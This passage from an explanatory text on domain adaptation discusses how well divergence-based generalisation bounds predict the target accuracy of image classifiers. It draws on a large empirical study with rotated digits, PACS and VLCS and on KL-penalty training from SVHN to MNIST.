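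None of this contradicts the bound, which only sets a maximum for the rise in error, so the actual rise can be small even when the divergence is large. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) notes that the discrepancy term in the older bounds of Ben-David and colleagues can similarly be at its maximum even when generalising to the new distribution is intuitively easy.

*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) reports the most direct test on images. The researchers trained about 12,000 source-only classifiers on rotated digits, PACS and VLCS (photographs from several datasets). For each set of source domains, they tried 100 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and weight decay. They used each model's features to estimate every term in the bounds of Ben-David and colleagues: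 the source error, the joint error λ, and how well a classifier could tell source features from target features.

The theory had limited power to predict which models would do well on the target. The joint error was mostly small, as the theory assumes. But many models generalised well even though a classifier could easily tell the two domains apart from the models' features. Source accuracy predicted target accuracy reasonably well, but models with the same source accuracy differed considerably on the target.

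Vedantam and colleagues didn't measure KL, but it must be large whenever a classifier can easily tell the domains apart. If the classifier identifies the domain correctly 95% of the time, with equal numbers of examples from each, the total variation distance is at least 0.9 and KL is at least 1.6 nats in either direction. The KL bound then allows nearly any error rate in deployment, however accurate the deployed model turns out to be.

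Some other measures predicted target accuracy better. They included the entropy of the model's predictions, which reflects how uncertain they are, and measures based on the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to the weights. MMD was also a good predictor, so the result doesn't count against every measure of distance between domains.

All of these studies observed models trained without alignment. Even if divergence is a poor guide to which of those models will transfer, reducing it during training could still help, as the gains on rotated digits suggest. The closest evidence comes from Wang and Mao, who tracked the sum of the two KL divergences while training with the KL penalty on SVHN to MNIST and found that it closely followed the test error. But both tend to fall early in any successful run, so a single run can't show whether encoders that end with a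 lower divergence also end with a lower error.
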